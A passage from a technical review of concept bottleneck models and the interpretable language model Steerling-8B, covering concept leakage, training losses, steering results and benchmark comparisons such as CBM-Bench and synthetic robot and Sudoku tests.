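| DBpedia | 21% → 76% | 99.3% → 99.2% | 35.1 → 37.6 |

Concept accuracy barely changed, so measuring it would not have revealed that the output layer was bypassing the concepts. Sun and colleagues describe steering without the adversary as close to random. That is fair for SST2, where guessing gives 50%, but on AG News and DBpedia steering without the adversary succeeded two to three times as often as guessing would. The adversary reduced fluency only slightly except on SST2, where perplexity doubled. On Yelp, both versions had about twice the perplexity of an ordinary fine-tuned model (6.6). Sun and colleagues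 consider such differences small, because broken sentences can have a perplexity of about 500.

A chatbot built in the same work has four concepts, two for detecting harmless and harmful requests and two for controlling the reply. It classified almost every request correctly, and steering its replies worked 91% of the time.

A linear classifier can miss concept information that the output layer can use. Suppose r has two entries, and is equally likely to be (1, 1) or (−1, −1) for sports texts, and equally likely to be (1, −1) or (−1, 1) for business texts. No linear classifier can fully separate the two topics, and L_D is lowest when the classifier gives each a probability of 0.5, which is also what L_E rewards. But the output layer could make "goal" likely at (1, 1), "team" at (−1, −1), "profit" at (1, −1) and "shares" at (−1, 1). Sports texts would then always get sports words, whatever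 the named concepts were set to. The steering results suggest that the trained models did not rely heavily on such encodings, but they don't measure how much concept information r still contains.

### How Steerling-8B divides its representation

Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable models, used far more concepts. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a language model with 8 billion parameters, about 33,000 named concepts and about 100,000 unnamed ones that the model discovers during training. Steerling-8B fills in hidden tokens in blocks of 64, in any order within a block, instead of writing strictly from left to right. Just before the output layer, it divides h into three parts:

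h = n + u + r.

The named part n is the sum of one learned vector per named concept, each multiplied by that concept's score. The unnamed part u is the same kind of sum over the discovered concepts, and r is the remainder. Both u and r are residual paths. The output layer is linear, so each token's logit is exactly the sum of the contributions from n, u and r.

Since r is defined as h − n − u, the three parts always add up to h, so the output layer receives as much information as it would without any concepts. How much of that information each part carries depends only on the training.

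*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described the first published design, which was stricter because its output layer received only n + u. The technical report *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) explains that the company kept r because the model was noticeably less capable without it. One likely reason is that u can vary along at most 256 directions, far fewer than h, because the company built the vectors of all the discovered concepts from 256 shared ones to save memory. The discovered concepts must therefore overlap heavily, and u cannot reproduce everything that n leaves out.

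### The losses behind Steerling-8B

The published objective has four terms:

L_Y + λL_C + λ_rec L_rec + λ_ind L_ind.

L_Y is the cross-entropy for the hidden tokens. The concept loss L_C has to work with coarse labels, because an automatic annotator marks which concepts appear in a chunk of text but not where. For web text, a chunk is about 150 tokens. The loss combines a concept's scores at the hidden tokens t into the probability that it appears at least once,

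1 − Πₜ (1 − ĉₜ),

and compares this with the chunk's label by cross-entropy. Scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 at three tokens give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.78. One high score is therefore enough for a concept that is present. An absent concept needs a tiny score everywhere, since 100 tokens with scores of only 0.01 already give a probability of 0.63. Ismail and colleagues describe unlabelled concepts as unknown, not absent, but the formula treats them as absent. If the annotator overlooks a concept, the loss pushes its score down throughout the chunk.

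The reconstruction loss L_rec is the squared distance between u and h − n*, where n* is the named part computed from the true labels. If u matched this target and the model predicted every named concept correctly, r would be zero. But the target also includes anything the labels miss, so when the annotator overlooks "sport", this loss trains the unnamed concepts to represent it.

The independence loss L_ind discourages such overlap. It is the sum of the squared covariances between every entry of n and every entry of u, and training changes only u to reduce it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* argues that a linear measure is appropriate because the output layer adds the parts linearly. However, the softmax that then turns the logits into probabilities is not linear. L_ind would not penalize the code for sports and business texts described above either, because r averages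 (0, 0) for both topics.

The company also took steps against leakage in the named scores. At the start of training, the program always computed n from the true labels, as in independent training. It then gradually mixed in the model's own predictions. Their share reached half by the end of the main run and 100% by the end of a shorter second stage, so the protection was gone by the end of training.

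The independence loss rose sharply in the last third of the main run. According to the report, this was due to the growing reliance on predicted concepts, combined with a schedule that hid too many tokens. In the second stage, the company added a penalty on the covariance between n and r, and randomly dropped parts of r at a rate of 0.3 instead of 0.1. It also limited each token to 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts. The independence loss fell from 1.91 to 1.55. These values are hard to interpret because covariance depends on the size of the vectors as well as their overlap.

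### How much passes through named concepts?

The company's main measure of concept use is

(|n·w| + |u·w|) / (|n·w| + |u·w| + |r·w|),

where w is the output layer's weight vector for a token. The average was 0.876 after the second stage. This is often described as the share that passes through concepts, but it combines named and unnamed ones. If n contributed 1 to a logit, u contributed 8 and r contributed 1, the measure would be 0.9, although only a tenth came from named concepts. It also ignores signs. Contributions of 5, −5 and 1 give 0.91, even though the first two cancel and r alone determines the total. The figure therefore doesn't show how much of a prediction depends on concepts that a person can read.

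Guide Labs also reports that removing r from the trained model had only a small effect on several standard benchmarks. This is more direct evidence that the model doesn't need r much for those tasks, though it is hard to reconcile with the company's decision to keep r to preserve capability. This result doesn't show how much the model relies on n relative to u. Removing only n would test the named concepts more directly.

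The company also reports that the model detects the named concepts with an area under the ROC curve of 96.2% and an average concept loss of 0.002. A low loss is easy to achieve because nearly all concepts are absent from any given chunk. If each chunk had ten labels, giving every concept the same constant score would already achieve a loss of about 0.003. The company also had a language model judge how well each concept's name matched the tokens that its vector favours most, and the average score was 3.77 out of 5.

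Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.2% for Llama 2 7B and 67.3% for OLMo 2 7B, both of which used more computing power in training. In smaller experiments, adding the concept module had little effect on how quickly the models improved with more computing power.

### Training for steering, and an outside test

To steer Steerling-8B towards a concept, the company adds the concept's vector to the network's internal features at several layers. After the main training run, about a third of the concepts did not respond at any strength. The model had never met such additions in training. The second stage therefore included four short phases that rehearsed steering with two extra losses:

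−ln ĉ

−ln (total probability of tokens typical of the concept).

Both losses apply at the positions where the program adds the vector. The first rewards a high score for the concept, and the second rewards output that expresses the concept.

A language model scored the results from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for text quality, and the company combined the two averages with a harmonic mean. Steering scored 1.02 after the main run and 1.15 after the second stage. Just describing the concept in the prompt scored 1.16 after the main run. In a shorter comparison, the steering phases raised the score from 1.09 to 1.19, mostly by making the text more fluent.

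In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) independently tested Steerling-8B on 400 short patient cases. The model recognised 51 of the 144 that needed urgent attention. For the cases written by a physician, they then overwrote the scores of 20 named concepts associated with each type of hazard. The best setting, changing these scores to 0, corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but undid 25 of 47 correct detections. Setting randomly chosen concepts to 0 corrected 26 and undid 29. The percentile rule corrected 19 and undid 24.

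Basu and colleagues also found that 99.92% of the named concept scores were below 0.01, and concluded that these concepts contribute very little to the model's representation. The low scores alone don't prove this, because the concept loss trains the model to give every absent concept a low score. The failed corrections are stronger evidence, but they come from one medical task and a model not yet trained to follow instructions. The team also overwrote scores, whereas the company's method adds vectors at several layers. The test shows that editing seemingly relevant concepts can fail, but it doesn't show whether leakage was the cause.

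### Leakage tests with no counterpart for text generators

*Measuring What Matters* and other studies have computed the concepts-task and interconcept leakage scores for image models. No published study appears to have done so for a language model that generates text. The nearest case is the news classifier described earlier, which has only four possible answers. Steerling-8B predicts one of 100,281 tokens at every position, while its concept labels describe whole chunks, so the scores would need some adaptation. No published study seems to have tested text-generating models by withholding concepts or shuffling their labels, either.

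Both text generators leak by Espinosa Zarlenga's definition because they have residual paths. In practice, this matters if the residual path repeats information that the named concepts should control. Ismail and colleagues come closest to measuring this with a "probing gap". They train classifiers to detect concepts from the concept path and from the residual, then subtract the residual's area under the ROC curve from the concept path's. The gap stayed positive in models of different sizes. But it would also be positive if the areas were 0.95 and 0.90, when the residual would reveal the concepts almost as well as the concept path does.

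It is also unclear whether the named concepts are redundant with each other, since the independence loss compares them only with the other parts of h. Outside researchers could study both problems in the released model, for example by training new classifiers on u and r. They cannot easily determine what effect each loss has, because Guide Labs has not released the training code.

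## Which objectives hold up under a common test?

Papers that propose a new loss usually report that it beats older ones by a point or two. These papers often use the same dataset but rarely the same training procedure. *Measuring What Matters* surveyed 123 papers on concept bottleneck models published since 2020, and 72 used the CUB bird dataset. Even on CUB, the same kind of model can score ten points higher in one paper than in another.

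### Why gains from different papers cannot be compared

The table shows the species accuracy that four papers report on CUB. The second column is for an ordinary soft model trained jointly, and the third is for a network without concepts.

| Paper | Joint model | Network without concepts | Best concept model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues | 80.1% | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou | 80.1% | 82.3% | 84.1% |
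| Galliamov and colleagues | 70.8% | 91.9% | 77.8% |
| Alshami and colleagues | 70% | 73% | 74% |

Galliamov and colleagues' best model, which includes their information penalty, is less accurate than Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou's unmodified joint model. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou's best model beats their own network without concepts, but it is almost eight points less accurate than Galliamov and colleagues' network without concepts. The measured drop in accuracy from using concepts is therefore two points or twenty-one, depending on the paper.

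Training time explains most of the difference between the joint models. Galliamov and colleagues gained 8.7 points just by training their joint model ten times as long, which brought it close to the 80.1% reported in the older papers. Their penalty added less than 2 points at either training length.

Changing the image network from Inception to the smaller ResNet-18 lowered the joint model's accuracy to 68.3%, a larger change than the penalty made. In the paper's main comparison, the ordinary models use Inception and 100 training passes, the autoregressive model uses Inception and 200, and IntCEM uses ResNet-34 and 300. Comparing each model with its own penalised version is therefore fair, but comparing the autoregressive model with IntCEM is not.

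The number of concepts has a less predictable effect. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou used all 312 attributes, yet their joint and independent models were exactly as accurate as Koh and colleagues' models with 112. Shortening the list matters more, especially for independent training. With a tenth of the concepts, their joint model lost 5 points and their independent model lost 42, so the choice of concept list can affect which scheme looks better.

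The lower figures from Alshami and colleagues may partly reflect smaller images (224 pixels wide, compared with 299 in many earlier experiments) and less training data, since they trained on 4,796 photographs and left 1,198 out of both the training and test sets. The 91.9% for a network without concepts is harder to explain. A network pretrained on many more bird photographs might reach 91.9%, but that figure would then be a fair benchmark only for concept models with the same pretraining.

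Small gains may also be due to chance. CUB has 5,794 test photographs, so an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about half a percentage point. Testing two models on the same photographs cancels some of this error but does not remove the variation between training runs. The half-point gain from the concept orthogonal loss on CUB is close to what chance alone could produce.

### Six models trained the same way

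*CBM-Bench* avoids many of these problems. Alshami and colleagues trained six models with the same image network, ResNet-50, and averaged each result over three runs. Most models were trained for 300 passes through the data, but the autoregressive model had its own three-stage schedule. The datasets were CUB, PartImageNet (40 object parts and 158 classes) and a version of Pascal-Part with one object per photograph (89 parts and 20 classes).

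The table gives task accuracy followed by concept accuracy. The last three concept models pass hard concepts to the label predictor f.

| Model | CUB | PartImageNet | Pascal-Part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, soft | 70% / 95% | 71% / 99% | 80% / 96% |
| Concept embedding | 73% / 96% | 75% / 98% | 81% / 96% |
| Minimal | 74% / 72% | 72% / 98% | 83% / 77% |
| Autoregressive | 72% / 96% | 9% / 98% | 58% / 97% |
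| Normal distribution, covariance per image | 73% / 96% | 10% / 98% | 70% / 96% |
| Normal distribution, one covariance | 73% / 96% | 10% / 98% | 52% / 96% |
| No concepts | 73% / – | 77% / – | 89% / – |

On CUB, the field's most popular dataset, all six models are within four points of each other in task accuracy, and the network without concepts is in the middle of the range.

On PartImageNet, the hard models fail because the concepts give little information about the class. The parts, such as "quadruped head" and "reptile foot", cover only 11 broad categories. If the 158 classes were equally common, someone who knew only the category would guess the class correctly 7% of the time. Knowing which parts are visible helps a little more, which fits the 12% accuracy that Alshami and colleagues obtained from the true concepts.

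High concept accuracy is easy to reach on this dataset, because an average training photograph shows about three of the 40 parts. A model that always answered "absent" would be right about 92% of the time.

On Pascal-Part, the hard models still trail the soft ones by at least ten points, even though the dataset has more than four concepts per class. These concepts may not be enough to identify the class, since many of the parts, such as "head" and "tail", belong to several kinds of animal. But missing information cannot be the only cause, because the two models with a normal distribution have the same concepts and the same concept accuracy, yet their task accuracies differ by 18 points. This gap probably reflects the difficulty of training hard models.

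### Does the minimal model's loss damage its concepts?

The minimal model has the best task accuracy on CUB and by far the worst concept accuracy. Its concept accuracy of 72% is lower than that of a model that always predicts "absent". The task loss may have moved the concept scores away from their labels, which would raise task accuracy and lower concept accuracy.

The other results make a fault in the objective less likely. Distorting the concepts could lower the task loss most on PartImageNet, because their true values are of so little use for the task, yet the minimal model predicts 98% of them correctly. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, which introduced the loss, reports that even the strongest penalty lowered concept accuracy on CUB by only half a point.

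The noise the method adds during training is not a good explanation either. Alshami and colleagues used the usual targets of 3 and −3 and noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the logits reached their targets, the noise would change the sign of only about one logit in 740.

A more likely cause is the set-up, such as a poorly placed threshold between "present" and "absent", which could make many of the yes-or-no answers wrong even if the scores are informative. The model's results on SUB, the test with swapped bird attributes, also suggest a set-up problem. Its rate of detecting new attributes had a standard deviation of 18 points across training runs, compared with less than 2 for every other model. Alshami and colleagues also list a single set of loss weights for this model, whereas the original experiments varied the penalty by dataset. Measuring the area under the ROC curve would help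 settle the question because it does not depend on a threshold.

### Purity and leakage

*CBM-Bench* introduces a purity score, which measures whether each true concept matches one predicted concept much better than any other. It starts from the variation of information between true concept i and predicted concept j,

VIᵢⱼ = H(cᵢ | ĉⱼ) + H(ĉⱼ | cᵢ),

which is zero when each determines the other. The agreement between them is

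Aᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + VIᵢⱼ).

A concept's purity is its highest agreement minus its second highest, and the model's score is the average over all concepts.

Suppose half the birds have red wings and half have white bellies, independently of each other, and the model predicts both perfectly. The true "red wing" label has an agreement of 1 with its own prediction. Its variation of information with the "white belly" prediction is 1 + 1 = 2 bits, which gives an agreement of 0.33. The purity of "red wing" is therefore 0.67. If both predictions depended only on red wings, they would agree with the label equally well and the purity would be 0.

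Hard models had higher purity than soft ones on all three datasets, in line with their near-zero leakage. Raising λ, the weight on the concept loss, improved purity slightly, and every model had its highest purity at λ = 1, the largest value tested.

The purity score has two weaknesses that make it unsuitable for comparing datasets. It penalises correct predictions of concepts that occur together. If every bird with a red wing also had a black beak, perfect predictions of both would have a purity of 0. The score is also lower for rare concepts. If two independent concepts each occur on 5% of birds, perfect predictions have a purity of only 0.36. Parts in PartImageNet are rare and often appear together, which may explain much of the lower purity there.

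Soft scores could also be at a disadvantage because they take many values. If a score varies among birds with the same label, H(ĉⱼ | cᵢ) rises and agreement falls, even if the variation only reflects harmless uncertainty about a blurred photograph. The size of this effect depends on how finely the calculation divides the scores.

### How many concepts does a prediction need?

Alshami and colleagues also tested whether a model relies on a few concepts or many. They ranked the concepts for each class by how much they affect that class's logit, set them to zero one at a time, and plotted the accuracy. A small area under this curve means accuracy falls quickly. On CUB, the area was 0.07 to 0.09 for the hard models, 0.10 for the ordinary soft model, 0.11 for the minimal model and 0.47 for the concept embedding model. The embedding model's predictions seem to depend on many concepts, so a person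 who reads only the top few will miss much of the reason for a prediction.

The paper concludes that hard models rely more sharply on a small set of concepts. This holds on CUB, but the area under the accuracy curve also depends on the model's starting accuracy. A model that starts at 10% cannot have an area much above 0.10, however slowly its accuracy declines. Dividing each area by starting accuracy gives a fairer comparison. On PartImageNet, this ratio is about 0.09 for the ordinary soft model and 0.08 to 0.11 for the hard ones. On Pascal-Part, it is 0.14 for the soft model and 0.22 to 0.27 for the hard ones, which reverses the conclusion.

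Setting a concept to zero also means "absent" for a hard concept, but in the minimal model it puts the logit halfway between the two targets. This may explain part of the difference between models.

### A risk score without any corrections

*CBM-Bench* combines three of its measures into an intervention risk,

leakage + (1 − pointing score) + (1 − purity),

where the pointing score is the share of a concept's evidence that lies in the annotated region. Hard models had lower risk, and soft models often had higher accuracy. Alshami and colleagues call the score a heuristic and report its parts separately.

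The score is computed without correcting any concepts, so it can be a poor guide to how corrections will affect the answer. The clearest example is PartImageNet, where the hard models have low risk but their concepts carry so little information about the class that corrections may be safe without being much use. Conversely, the intervention-aware model IntCEM leaks heavily but still improves steadily when people correct it.

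The six models did not include IntCEM, the energy-based model, the latent class model, or any model trained with the concept orthogonal loss, L_int or L_mono. *CBM-Bench* also covers five models that learn without concept labels, but each keeps its own image network and training procedure, so differences in their results cannot be attributed to the loss alone.

### Tests where the right answer is known

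On real photographs, it is hard to tell whether a failure comes from the loss, the labels or a missing concept, so *Measuring What Matters* uses artificial data. Its first benchmark contains pictures of two types of cartoon robot, Glorps and Drents. A known rule assigns the type from eight body parts, with a little randomness in borderline cases. Four of the ten foot shapes appear only in the test pictures.

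Four models were trained on several concept lists. The probabilistic model represents each concept by a random vector. The first list has seven of the parts in the rule. The second replaces "pointy feet" with a separate concept for each foot shape seen in training, as an annotator might, so it cannot describe new foot shapes. A third version uses the second list with labels from CLIP. The table shows accuracy before and after correcting all the concepts of robots whose predictions seemed likely to change.

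| Model | Parts from the rule | Incomplete list | Incomplete list, CLIP labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5% → 92.0% | 77.6% → 85.7% | 71.9% → 53.6% |
| Concept embedding | 84.2% → 89.2% | 85.8% → 87.6% | 84.8% → 84.8% |
| Probabilistic | 86.8% → 90.2% | 86.1% → 86.1% | 82.1% → 73.8% |
| Energy-based | 87.3% → 91.0% | 74.0% → 84.3% | 83.8% → 72.9% |

A network without concepts reached 88%. With the right parts, every concept model overtook it after corrections, and the ordinary model rose from near the bottom to the top. None of the concept models beat the network without concepts when the list was incomplete. Three of them can pass extra information to f, but that did not make up for the missing concept. A classifier trained on the robots with unfamiliar feet could recover the foot shape from the concept embeddings with 99% accuracy, but f had been trained on familiar feet and made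 little use of that information.

A second version of the robot task shows how the loss affects corrections. In this version, seven in eight robots are Glorps, and a robot's type depends on only three parts. Correcting every concept raised the ordinary model from 83.9% to 97.3% and the concept embedding model from 86.4% to 95.9%. The probabilistic model stayed at about 87.5%, the share of Glorps, until every concept was corrected.

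The difference comes from how training treats the values that a correction inserts. In the ordinary model, f learns from true concepts. In the concept embedding model, random corrections during training let the task loss shape the vectors for "present" and "absent". In the probabilistic model, those vectors are trained only to match the concept detector. The detector cannot detect some parts in such small pictures, so the two vectors for those parts are almost the same, and replacing one with the other gives f almost no new information. This supports training on corrected concepts, at least for concepts that the encoder detects badly.

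### Why a leakage score of zero can mislead

The energy-based model's near-zero leakage score is misleading because the model predicts the answer from the image and switches to its concepts only when someone corrects one.

*Measuring What Matters* tests for this problem by "correcting" a model with its own concept predictions, rounded to yes or no. No concept changes its yes-or-no value, so a model that used only those values would give the same answer. On the robots that received these corrections, the energy-based model lost 6 points with the incomplete list and 44.5 points with CLIP labels. Correcting the CLIP-labelled concepts with their true values led to a similar loss of 43.2 points. Most of the loss therefore came from switching to a prediction based on concepts.

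The ordinary model lost 11.3 points in the same test with CLIP labels, compared with 14.7 when given true values. With the parts from the rule, it lost no points when given its own answers and gained 25.4 when given true values. The test doesn't require estimating mutual information, and it also detects information that bypasses the concepts.

The study also retrained the energy-based model on the incomplete concept list without the two concept loss terms, and accuracy before corrections rose by about 8 points. The model uses the same image features for the concepts and the answer, so learning a poor list of concepts had made those features less useful for the task.

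In the second benchmark, models judge whether a completed Sudoku board is valid. There are 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block, and together they determine the answer. Models could leave uncertain boards to a person, but had to aim for 99% accuracy on the rest. With clear images, the ordinary and probabilistic models each handled about 80% of the boards alone, the concept embedding model 73%, the energy-based model 53%, and a network without concepts 3%. With less clear images, the ordinary model handled 59% and none of the others more than 40%. The ordinary model, which has the simplest design, did best overall, but this task suits it unusually well because the concept list is complete and the rule is known.

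These benchmarks compare whole architectures more than losses, and most of the results come from simple pictures. The study did find a similar pattern with CLIP labels on real images. For 25 CUB bird species, correcting all the concepts lowered a label-free model from 84.8% to 44.5% and raised a model trained on human annotations from 39.6% to 70.6%. This reversed the two models' ranking, though the result comes from a single training run. On Derm7pt, a set of skin images, corrections raised the human-labelled model from 69.0% to 83.8% and slightly lowered the label-free one.

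### Equally accurate models that reason differently

Task accuracy often cannot show which loss makes a model use its concepts best, because many models can be almost equally accurate while relying on different concepts. Researchers call such a group a Rashomon set. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Feng, Zhang and colleagues, presents a way to find several of these models in one training process. The method attaches small trainable modules to a shared network, saves versions during training, and adds an objective that rewards differences in the concepts. The resulting models were more diverse than those from other methods, and training them took much less memory.

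This matters for comparing losses because each training run produces only one member of the set. Suppose the old loss gives a model that relies on "forest background", and a new loss gives an equally accurate one that relies on "red wing". The new loss may have caused the improvement, or the old loss might have produced the better model from a different random start. Telling these cases apart takes several runs with each loss, and the runs should be compared on their concepts as well as their answers.

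It also weakens the argument that better concepts must reduce accuracy. If many models fit the task equally well, a regulariser can favour the ones with better concepts while losing little accuracy. A regulariser cannot supply missing information, so it would not fix the hard models on PartImageNet.

A designer could use such a set by keeping the models within a point of the best accuracy and choosing the one that responds best to corrections on held-out images. The model that is most accurate before corrections may not be the most accurate after them. In the robot benchmark, *Measuring What Matters* prevented the ordinary model from using "has knees", a relevant concept that it could not detect. The restricted model was more accurate before corrections, but correcting every concept added only 1 to 2 points. The same corrections added about 8 points to the unrestricted model, which ended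 up more accurate.

Feng and colleagues suggest other uses for the set, such as choosing a model that confuses two particular classes less often, or declining to answer when equally accurate models disagree. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because all the models in the set may learn the same mistake if, for example, every CUB photograph of a species has the same wrong beak label.
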